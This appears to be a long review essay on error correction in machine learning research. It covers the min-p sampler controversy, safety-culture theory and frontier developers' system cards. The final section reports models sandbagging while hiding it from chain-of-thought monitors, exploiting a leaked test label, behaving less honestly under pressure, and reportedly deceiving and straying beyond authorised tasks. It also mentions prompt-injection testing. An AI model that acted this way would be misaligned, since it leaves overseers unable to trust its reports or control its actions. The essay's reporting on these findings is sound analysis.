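A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler is the rule for drawing one of them. Basic sampling draws from the whole list. Top-p, a common alternative, adds tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 90%, and draws only from those. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

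Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1%. Top-p set to 90% keeps the first three. Min-p set to 0.1 has a cut-off of 8%, so it keeps only the first. If the model were less certain and gave the top token 20%, the cut-off would fall to 2% and more tokens could qualify. Min-p is meant to let users raise the temperature for more varied text without making it incoherent.

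The paper claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity. It cited benchmarks, scores from a language-model judge, human ratings, and the method's popularity with programmers. ICLR 2025 selected it for an oral presentation, as it did about the top 1% of submissions, and it had the conference's 18th-highest review score.

A doctoral student at Stanford then spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that researchers could make almost any sampler win by choosing which results to show. The student took the problem to Rylan Schaeffer, another Stanford researcher.

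### The re-analysis

In the original human study, 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity on a ten-point scale. The paper described the study as a comparison of min-p with top-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that the data also contained ratings for basic sampling. These made up a third of all the scores, and the original paper had left them out without explanation.

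Nguyen and colleagues had written that min-p "consistently" scored higher "across all settings", based on a single significance test of the pooled ratings. A pooled test can show only that min-p did better on average. Half of the data came from a low-diversity condition in which top-p was set so strictly that its stories were nearly alike and scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Nguyen and colleagues later described this condition as experimental and told the critics to focus on the other one.

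Schaeffer and colleagues did so, and tested each comparison separately. Two ratings, three temperatures and two rival samplers gave 12 comparisons, and min-p was significantly better in 5 of them at the usual 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, min-p was significantly better only in quality against basic sampling at the highest temperature.

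This undermines the claim of consistent superiority, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. If it were no better than its rivals, we would expect fewer than one of the 12 tests to be significant, but five were. The tests aren't independent, though, because the same people rated the same stories.

Both analyses account for differences between readers but not for chance differences between stories, because every participant read the same three stories for each sampler and setting. Basic sampling has no diversity setting, so participants rated it twice at each temperature under the same conditions. At temperature 1, its average diversity score was 7.08 the first time and 7.66 the second. Ten of min-p's 12 leads were smaller than that 0.58-point difference.

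The language-model judge compared each sampler with a common opponent. The paper reported win rates of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that other settings gave 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, so the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p, its own method, and the lower of two for top-p. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so none of the differences means much. Min-p's best setting, at a higher temperature, won 56.5% of its comparisons, but only 52.9% with a different seed.

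The critics also re-tested the samplers with equal tuning budgets, because min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tried 31 temperatures and up to six further settings per sampler on 18 models. They then compared each sampler's best score over the same number of settings. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

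Nguyen and colleagues objected that most of the models had received prompts in the wrong format. The critics had copied that format from the Nguyen group's own notebook, but they reran everything. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p now came out ahead for two models.

The re-test is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a user can get on this benchmark. It provides little evidence about creative writing, and it doesn't test the narrower claim that min-p keeps text coherent at high temperatures, because each sampler's best score could come from a low temperature. The original figures do support that claim. At a temperature of 1.5, one model solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At 0.7, it solved about 35% with either, so someone who only wants correct answers can turn the temperature down.

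### What the authors corrected and kept

Nguyen and colleagues fixed some factual problems quickly. On 15 March 2025, after the critics had contacted them, they added the missing ratings to the final conference version. They also withdrew a claim that more than 54,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, used min-p and had a total of 1.1 million stars, or user bookmarks. The critics had added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and found only 453,000.

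Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, calls the adoption figures "fabricated". The earlier critique called them "unsubstantiated", which fits the evidence better. Nguyen and colleagues say the numbers came from a GitHub search for terms like "min_p" that returned many false positives. Relying on that search was careless, but it was not fabrication. The error still mattered, because three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised the method's adoption.

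The replacement text cites the popularity of large software libraries that include min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this misleading too, because most users of a library may never select that option. A later revision refers more cautiously to min-p's "availability and potential for impact" and explains the mistaken search in an appendix.

The revision also softens the account of the human study. It no longer says that min-p won consistently across all settings, and it calls the participants' written comments "varied". In those comments, the critics had counted more people who preferred basic sampling than who preferred min-p. But the revision still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and the abstract of *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) in the official proceedings still reports "a clear preference" for it.

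They replied mainly with a second human study, which used longer stories and instructions to penalise incoherent text. They explained that the software in the first study applied temperature after removing unlikely tokens instead of before, which hid the differences between samplers. At temperature 3, min-p now scored 5.80 for quality, while top-p scored 1.23. At temperature 1, where scores were generally higher, min-p led basic sampling by less than 0.3 points. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that min-p helps mainly in conditions that people who want good text would avoid.

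The software can't fully explain the change. Basic sampling removes no tokens, so the order of the steps shouldn't affect it, yet its quality score at temperature 2 fell from about 7.8 in the first study to 1.3 or less in the second. The longer stories and stricter instructions may explain some of the drop.

The critics also dispute a diversity score in the second study. Nguyen and colleagues report 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2, but the critics calculate 5.80 from the posted data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest in the study and would support the argument for using min-p at high temperatures, but several ordinary settings score above 5.80. Nguyen and colleagues still report 7.80 in the later revision, though they thank Schaeffer and Kazdan there for discussions that improved the paper.

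Schaeffer objects that the authors changed the conference version after peer review, so no reviewer assessed the changes. The authors acknowledged some of them in a public comment, which Schaeffer calls misleading and incomplete. Leaving known errors in the final version would surely have been worse, but ICLR had no procedure for reconsidering the paper. According to Schaeffer, the programme chairs told the critics to post a comment on the paper's public page, and the paper kept its oral presentation.

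### Later papers that used min-p

*Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling as a remedy, but 81% of answer pairs still exceeded a similarity score of 0.7. They concluded that developers would have to address the problem in training.

Schaeffer argues that this conclusion is unsupported because nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. His objection is reasonable, since min-p only removes options at a fixed temperature, and it would be surprising if that made the answers more varied. The failure of one sampler also doesn't show that every other sampler would fail. However, the paper's main finding, that the answers are alike, doesn't depend on min-p.

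At ICLR 2026, another oral paper introduced p-less sampling, whose only setting is the temperature, and used min-p as one of its main baselines. Schaeffer says the paper repeated the unequal tuning. In its own wider search on one model, top-p scored 0.264 on its accuracy measure and p-less scored 0.267. Its human evaluation compared p-less at temperature 2 with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so both the sampler and the temperature differed. He grants that a sampler that needs no tuning would be useful, and for such a method matching a well-tuned rival is a reasonable result.

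### Trying to publish the critique

Schaeffer reports that conferences have rejected the min-p critique more than once. Some reviewers thought it was wrong to "go after" a single paper, so the critics added p-less sampling as a second case and proposed general standards for evaluation. A reviewer at ICML 2026 then called those standards "largely well known" and gave the paper the lowest mark for originality. Other reviewers suggested submitting it to a workshop or the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

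ICML also referred the paper for ethics review, over concern that it might contain "insinuations of misconduct". The ethics reviewer advised the critics to remove or neutralise accusatory wording. Schaeffer replies that the criticised authors had acknowledged the problems by changing their own paper.

This is one side's account, and Schaeffer selected the excerpts. The reviewers may also have had sound objections, since the new experiments cover only one benchmark. They could also reasonably ask for neutral wording in a paper titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. But a request to change the tone doesn't address the statistical criticisms, and a rule against examining single papers would make it hard to correct any paper.

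### The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a new conference track in a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, with the min-p critique as the model submission. Journal editorial boards can publish corrections and force retractions, but conferences leave both to the authors.

Critics can post on social media, but those posts are easy to miss and no independent expert has checked them. In one case the position paper describes, a researcher found that a new optimiser had been compared against a badly tuned baseline. He announced this on Twitter but never wrote it up because he thought the field wouldn't value the publication. Formal critiques can go unnoticed too. One in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

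Under the proposal, experts would review each critique for accuracy, importance and a constructive tone, and the criticised researchers could respond. The conference would link accepted critiques to the original papers. The track would also cover papers whose results reproduce but don't support their conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite as a precedent the track NeurIPS created for datasets, which had also struggled under the ordinary review criteria.

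The two main risks they discuss are that a track for critiques could attract nitpicking or personal attacks, and that the critiques could themselves be wrong. Even without such a track, one team that had challenged a defence against adversarial images found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Some researchers may also think the track unnecessary, since conferences occasionally accept critical papers, and NeurIPS gave one an award in 2021. A separate track might also make it easier for reviewers in the main programme to send critiques elsewhere.

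No large conference appears to have adopted the proposal. In April 2026, Schaeffer was still writing that the field had no mechanism for correcting itself. The nearest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, but it doesn't attach corrections to the original papers.

### Invented references and a sign error

In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS told Fortune that it had instructed reviewers to flag them, but that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have asked a language model to format a half-remembered reference. That is a fair defence of the results, but it also means neither the authors nor the reviewers had checked those references. NeurIPS did not announce any corrections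 or withdrawals in the statement Fortune quoted.

OpenAI responded much faster to a mathematical error. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

Outsiders found both the invented references and the problems in the min-p paper, and the people responsible responded fairly promptly each time. But only OpenAI withdrew whole papers. NeurIPS acknowledged the invented references without announcing a change to the record, and the min-p paper kept its main conclusion after particular facts were corrected.

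The kind of error explains part of the difference. A sign error can break a proof, and mathematicians can agree on where it happened. There is much more room to argue about whether a set of ratings shows that one sampler is "better". OpenAI also controlled its own manuscripts and lost little by removing three of 722, whereas withdrawing the min-p paper would have meant its authors losing a prestigious publication. The quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI, or any other company, would handle an error in a result it depended on.

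### Why a few cases can't give a rate

These cases are known because someone looked for an error and made it public. Three of 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but the error rate could be higher than 0.4% because nobody knows how many mistakes remain in the others. GPTZero checked thousands of papers for invented references, so that figure is closer to an error rate, but it covers only one kind of error.

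Public disputes also probably make correction look more hostile than it usually is. When authors accept a criticism and quietly upload a new version, few people hear about it. After the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge, some authors began correcting their papers without a dispute like the one over min-p.

Schaeffer calls the faults in the min-p paper "endemic". Two papers on the same topic are too few to establish that, although the optimiser re-tests found unequal tuning in a different part of the field. To measure how often errors get corrected, researchers could report confirmed mistakes in many papers to their authors and count the corrections a year later. The mistakes Bianchi and colleagues confirmed would be enough for a first attempt.

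## Safety models: what reporting and learning cultures require

People found the problems in the min-p paper and the invented NeurIPS references because anyone could check them. Most mistakes inside a company leave nothing for outsiders to check, so the company has to rely on its own staff to report them. Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long asked what makes people willing to report mistakes.

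### Reason's informed culture

Serious accidents are rare, so people who work with a dangerous technology can easily stop worrying about it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argues that the best way to keep them wary, and perhaps the only way, is to collect and share information about incidents, near misses and the state of the system. Reason, a psychologist, calls an organisation that does this an informed culture. It has four parts:

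- In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes, and everyone knows where the line is.
- In a flexible culture, authority passes in a crisis to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from reports and has the will to make major changes.

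Reason draws on two aviation schemes to identify five conditions for good reporting. Reporters need confidentiality and, as far as practicable, protection from discipline. The department that collects reports should be separate from the people who can punish reporters. Reporters should quickly hear something useful back, and the form should be easy to fill in. If a report is fully anonymous, analysts can't go back to the reporter with questions, and managers may dismiss it as the work of a troublemaker. Taking the reporter's name and deleting it later usually works better.

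Reason also rejects a blanket amnesty, because staff who watch a few colleagues break the rules every day would not find it credible. To decide whether someone deserves blame, investigators ask whether the person intended harm, was under the influence of drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a workable procedure. If none of these applies, they use a substitution test: would someone else with similar training and experience, seeing events as they unfolded, have acted differently? If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual only hides a fault in the system. Reason estimates from experience, not from a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

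Reason's evidence that culture prevents accidents is fairly thin. In 1995 the risk to passengers varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, and he attributes most of this to safety culture without separating it from money or national conditions. He also cites a Swedish study in which staff made more suggestions after a new incident-reporting scheme was introduced, but accidents did not fall significantly. After researchers trained staff to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. The study mainly concerned accidents to individual workers, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

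### One near miss, from discovery to a new procedure

Suppose Nora finishes her doctorate and joins a frontier developer. She writes a test of whether a new model can break into computer networks. Her script cuts off long answers, so the model fails tasks it was about to solve, and the company prepares to release it as harmless. Two days before the release, a colleague happens to rerun the test with a longer limit and the model succeeds. The company adds safeguards, and nobody is harmed.

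The colleague could easily have missed it, because everyone hoped for a low score and people have less reason to check a result they like. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential AI failures look like ordinary operation, and that repeated satisfactory use can make people trust a system more than they should.

The team then has to recognise what happened as a near miss. It could just as easily conclude that its checks worked, since someone caught the error in time, and then nobody would ask why catching it depended on luck.

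Nora now has to report her own mistake. According to Reason, people are deterred from reporting by the extra work, doubt that management will act, a natural wish to forget what happened and, above all, fear of reprisals. She may also worry about getting her colleague into trouble. If the report goes to the manager who sets her bonus, she has a good reason to leave out the awkward parts.

If Nora does report the error, the investigators may stop at "Nora made a mistake". Using the substitution test, they would also consider whether other engineers would have made the same mistake in her place. If three others had copied the same limit from an old script, retraining Nora would leave the fault in place. The company would need a new procedure, such as having a second person read complete answers before anyone relies on a low score.

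Someone with authority then has to put the procedure into practice, even if it delays the next release. Reason considers acting the hardest part of learning. He recalls a man from Barings Bank who said after its collapse that there had always seemed to be something more pressing to do. Nora and her colleagues also need to hear what changed, or they may not report the next near miss.

Learning from a near miss takes seven steps: noticing, recognising, reporting and investigating it, then designing a change, making the change and telling people about it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about one near miss in five gets through all seven (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), so a company with a good reporting form could still learn very little.

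### High-reliability organisations

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers then studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and electricity grids. In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified five habits that these high-reliability organisations share.

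The habit of high-reliability organisations most relevant to error reporting is preoccupation with failure. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), these organisations assume that their systems can fail in ways they have never seen. They study every near miss and treat an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They also consider several explanations of an event at once, maintain a small group that always knows what the system is doing, practise coping with surprises, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations.

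Some organizations reward people for admitting mistakes. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error. A sailor who reported losing a tool received a commendation, even though the report grounded all the aircraft. A conference prize for the most useful failed experiment would be similar, although a failed experiment rarely stops anyone else's work.

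Researchers chose these organisations because they had few disasters. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the five habits caused the good record, or whether some organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway. Carriers and power plants also repeat well-understood operations and discourage trial and error where a mistake could be disastrous, whereas machine learning researchers work mostly by trial and error.

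Dietterich applies the theory to organisations that use AI, such as police forces, and concludes that only those able to maintain high reliability should use AI in high-risk settings. Extending this conclusion to the companies that train the models is reasonable, but goes beyond Dietterich's argument.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes a more sceptical lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Dobbe aims this mainly at people who try to make AI safe by improving the model alone, but the lesson also implies a limit to error reporting. If everyone correctly follows an unsafe procedure, nobody has an error to report, so an organisation also needs to examine its procedures before anything goes wrong.

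### Edmondson's hospital study

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes a study in which Amy Edmondson reported in 1996 that well-led hospital units had more drug errors, the opposite of what she had expected. She studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 actual or potential preventable drug injuries per 1,000 patient days.

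Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 55% replied. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Ratings of the unit's performance and working relationships had almost the same correlation with detected errors. Sicker patients in the highly rated units don't seem to explain the pattern, which remained after adjusting for severity of illness.

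Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error data, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports and at 0.31 with errors that also turned up in chart reviews, as one would expect if coaching mainly affected reporting. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

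With only eight units, the estimates are imprecise. A 95% interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated less strongly with detected errors (0.55), and that correlation wasn't statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledges that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The study therefore doesn't show that open units are safer.

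### Why a low count is ambiguous

The number of reported errors depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they report. Suppose one laboratory makes 20 serious errors a year and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The first files 16 reports and the second files 4, so the laboratory with half as many errors appears to have four times as many.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If a company cuts its errors from 100 to 60 a year while the share it reports rises from 10% to 50%, the number of reports triples from 10 to 30. Punishing the company for that increase gives its staff a reason to report fewer errors. Later hospital research, such as Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, also uses reported medication errors as its outcome, so a fall could mean either fewer errors or less reporting.

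If managers treat every low count of reported errors as a warning, a company that really makes few errors can never show it. They need a second source of information that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as automatic logs. They could also plant known faults in a test system and see how many of them staff report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors of AI companies look beyond written policies and ask whether staff search for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident. This is a better test than counting reports, but it is much harder to score.

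### How research habits compare

Neither Reason nor the high-reliability researchers wrote about scientific papers, so comparing their requirements with machine learning means matching each one to the most similar research practice.

| What safety models require | Nearest habit in machine learning research | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting failures: staff report errors and near misses | Authors seldom publish failed experiments | A failed experiment need not involve a mistake |
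| Stating uncertainty: staff assume there are failures they haven't seen | Authors often leave out error bars and statistical tests | Error bars cover known sources of chance, not unknown ways to fail |
| Protecting critics: anyone can raise an alarm without reprisal | The min-p critics struggled to publish, and ICML sent their paper for ethics review | One dispute can't show how the field usually treats critics |
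| Changing practice: managers act on what they learn | Conferences rarely attach corrections to papers, though far more authors now share code | A conference has much less power over a laboratory than an employer has |

### The case that the habits carry over

Researchers who join frontier developers from machine learning research have spent years learning that a failed run isn't worth writing up. The incentives in their new jobs may be similar, if a successful release helps a career more than a cancelled one. They may also keep their old standards of proof and accept one good benchmark score as evidence that a model is safe.

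*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closest to making this argument about AI. It describes mainstream peer review as informal and "light-touch", with little reward for negative results or sharp criticism, and blames this for deference and group-think. It proposes that independent groups assume each major safety claim is wrong and try to disprove it. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide to describing the limitations of research, says the field's norms may make it harder for researchers even to recognise those limitations.

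In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that information technology workplaces have many of the conditions that preceded past disasters, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". They point out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals before the shuttle exploded. They support their claim with case histories and expect readers in the industry to recognise the conditions from experience, but they don't measure how common those conditions are.

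Researchers who leave failures out of papers may also leave them out of incident reports, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. It is strongest for standards of proof, because a company's safety tests often use the same kinds of benchmarks as papers. A researcher used to leaving out error bars may well leave them out of safety results too. The inference is weaker for near misses, which a researcher may never have had to report before joining a company.

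### Replies to the argument

Readers expect a paper, unlike an incident report, to present something new, so a researcher who omits a failed idea to save space may still be candid about a broken safety test. Reason doesn't discuss AI, but his account supports this view because he explains reporting mainly by working conditions rather than character. Edmondson's study also supports it, since nurses at just two hospitals differed from unit to unit in their willingness to report. If local managers can make that much difference, a researcher's publishing habits need not determine how candid she is at work.

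Publishing a failed idea also takes less courage than reporting a mistake. Nora could publish her failed layer without admitting that she did anything wrong, whereas reporting the faulty script means admitting an error that nearly led to an unsafe release. Someone could therefore be open about failed experiments and still hide mistakes, so a field that published every negative result wouldn't necessarily have a good reporting culture.

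A company can also promote people who find flaws, and it can require reports in a way that a conference can't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic and Microsoft with offering anonymous channels and promising to protect people who report concerns. These commitments match two of Reason's five conditions, but they don't show whether employees trust the channels. Reporting can also be worse at a company than in academia, because the employer controls a researcher's salary and can keep an embarrassing result confidential.

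Machine learning is unusually open. Researchers post preprints before peer review, and most empirical papers at the leading conferences now link to code. This openness helped critics reanalyse min-p and helped participants in the ICML challenge find real errors, but it exposes errors only in what researchers release. Nora's faulty script and the story of how close it came to causing harm would both stay inside the company.

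### Whether a company can install a culture

A company that accepts all of this may still not be able to adopt a safety culture as it would a new tool. Kroll and colleagues criticise risk-reduction "rituals" that nobody has shown to improve safety, and stress that safety takes continual effort. A company could open a reporting channel and announce a just culture without changing how it works.

Reason partly agrees. Social scientists disagree about whether culture is something an organisation "has", which managers can change, or something it "is", which grows out of the beliefs of everyone who works there. Reason mostly favours the first view, because practices are easier to change than values, and he expects new practices to change beliefs over time. But he also imagines a manager who concludes that the company has a safety culture because it has a reporting system, fair discipline and some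 expensive safety improvements. He would ask that manager whether the board discusses safety at its regular meetings, how many levels separate the head of safety from the chief executive, and whether a safety job helps or ends a career.

Trust is the hardest part of a reporting scheme to build. In work on aviation reporting that Reason draws on, O'Leary and Chappell warn that disciplining a single person because of a report could stop others from coming forward, even after the scheme has run well for years.

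## Frontier developers: how they report uncertainty, failures and incidents

If researchers bring their reporting habits from machine learning papers into companies, those habits should show in what frontier developers publish. The main document is the system card, which a developer releases with a new model to describe the tests it ran and their results.

Companies in every industry have commercial reasons to play down bad news, so selective reporting by a company wouldn't prove that its researchers learned the habit from writing papers. Missing error bars are harder to explain by commercial motives. A company with a large, real improvement loses nothing by printing a margin of error, so leaving it out looks more like habit.

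### Error bars in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for at least five of its more than 120 tables and charts. Many other results in the text have no range, but OpenAI often gives the sample size, which is enough for a rough calculation:

| Result | Sample | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| In replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 flags against 73, in 54,218 tasks | 30% to 69% fewer |
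| Astra exploited 45.5% of the targets in a hacking test | 22 targets | 27% to 65% |
| Misleading hints led Astra-based agents to misbehave in 0.00% of tasks | 151 tasks | 0% to 2.5% |
| The cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, just under a danger threshold of 80% | 60 questions | 67% to 88% |

The drop in serious flags is too large to put down to chance, though its size is uncertain. Chance could explain why GPT-6 Sol scored below the threshold, since one more correct answer would have taken it over. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to the model anyway, so the missing uncertainty range did no harm in this case, but it could matter a great deal if a release depended on one such test.

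OpenAI does report repeated attempts for some tests, such as three answers per question or ten tries per coding task, all from one trained model. Variation between training runs matters much less here than it did for Nora's claim about a method, because a release decision concerns a particular model. The uncertainty range should cover chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers.

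The card is also uneven about when it mentions significance. The chapters on the GPT-6 models use the phrase "statistically significant" five times, four times for declines and once for differences in general, although one passage also says that two models "improve significantly" on one test. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is similarly uneven on a smaller scale. Its only mention of error bars softens a small fall in factual accuracy.

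Each of these remarks may be correct, but checking mainly the bad results for statistical significance creates a bias. Suppose a new model and the old one are equally good at 20 tests. By luck, the new model will score slightly higher on about half and slightly lower on the rest. If the developer dismisses the losses as insignificant but counts the gains, the model appears to have improved on about half the tests and declined on none.

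Google spreads its results over more documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is a model card, which the company describes as a source of essential information, including known limitations. The company puts full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, it calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. That is candid, but readers can't tell whether an estimate might be wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

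### Tests that favour the newer model

OpenAI compares Astra mostly with its own earlier models, and it wrote some of the tests around those models' failures. One set uses prompts that attacking programs found while trying to trick earlier GPT models into giving dangerous help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the high-risk biology prompts 5.8% of the time, and Astra refused them 97.3% of the time.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each fails on 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of requests that the old model fails, it will score 0% and the new model about 90%. Bowman criticised researchers for reading too much into tests of this kind. OpenAI warns that low scores for its earlier models are to be expected, and it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. Astra is probably much harder to trick than the earlier models,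 but 5.8% is not a fair baseline.

The choice of metric also affects how secure a model appears. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries. Gray Swan, an outside security company, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published both figures, but the second is more useful to anyone facing a persistent attacker.

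Other scoring choices in the card raise the measured level of dangerous ability. On the laboratory-knowledge test, Astra answered 63.3% of questions correctly, but OpenAI also counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the danger threshold. In a test of attacks on a browser component, a model gets full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Reporting the best of five would inflate a claim of progress in a paper, but it is the right measure of a dangerous ability because a criminal can also try five times.

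Human baselines are another strength. OpenAI compares its biology scores with those of 36 virologists on one test, 19 scientists on another and 12 on a third. But practice varies widely between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, credits Anthropic with a high level of detail on biological and chemical tests of Claude 4 Opus, including human baselines. It lists no such tests for DeepSeek R1.

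### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers can also select results before they publish a card. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many private variants there and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

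If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone. This is the same effect as in Nora's best run, on a larger scale. LMArena's operators replied that private testing was a known policy open to all developers, and that new votes after release soon remove any advantage gained by luck.

The reply addresses luck but not tailoring. If a company uses the private tests to learn what voters like, new votes won't remove its advantage. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released for download ranked much lower. Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the question, since several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

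### Bad news and corrections

Developers admit more failures than one would expect from reading machine learning papers. Of the seven points that open the GPT-6 Astra card, four report improvements, but one reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading only that reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

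Anthropic reports in its summary that Mythos 5.1 misbehaves slightly more than Claude Opus 5 and is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". By comparison, only 12 of the 232 abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim sampled mentioned any negative result.

Some admissions do a company little harm, since a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its skill. Disclosures that a model hides its reasoning or lies under pressure have less obvious commercial appeal, so they are better evidence against the carry-over argument.

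The summaries can still be more favourable than the details. In a passage on conversations, OpenAI writes that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol "across all safety evaluations", though this may refer only to the tests in that passage. On a separate measure of safe behaviour in cybersecurity conversations, Astra's score fell from 0.983 to 0.970.

Developers also correct their cards, which conferences rarely do with papers. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after release, including to figures that named the wrong model. Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication, removing a quotation from a different model and correcting the card's account of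 an outside group's findings.

These logs put the correction where readers will find it, but they are less useful for judging how serious a mistake was. For example, OpenAI doesn't show the old health scores beside the new ones, so a reader of the current card can't tell whether the error had inflated the model's scores.

OpenAI also discloses problems with its tests. It found that some unfinished versions of Astra could work out how many answers were correct in a protein test from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly because of this data leakage. It also warns that Astra's perfect score on the browser test may reflect memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead.

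### Models that never get a card

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. If a company trains five models and shelves two after safety tests, outsiders see three cards, all for models that passed. The company was right to shelve the other two, but the public record leaves them out, just as a literature with positive-results bias leaves out failed experiments.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

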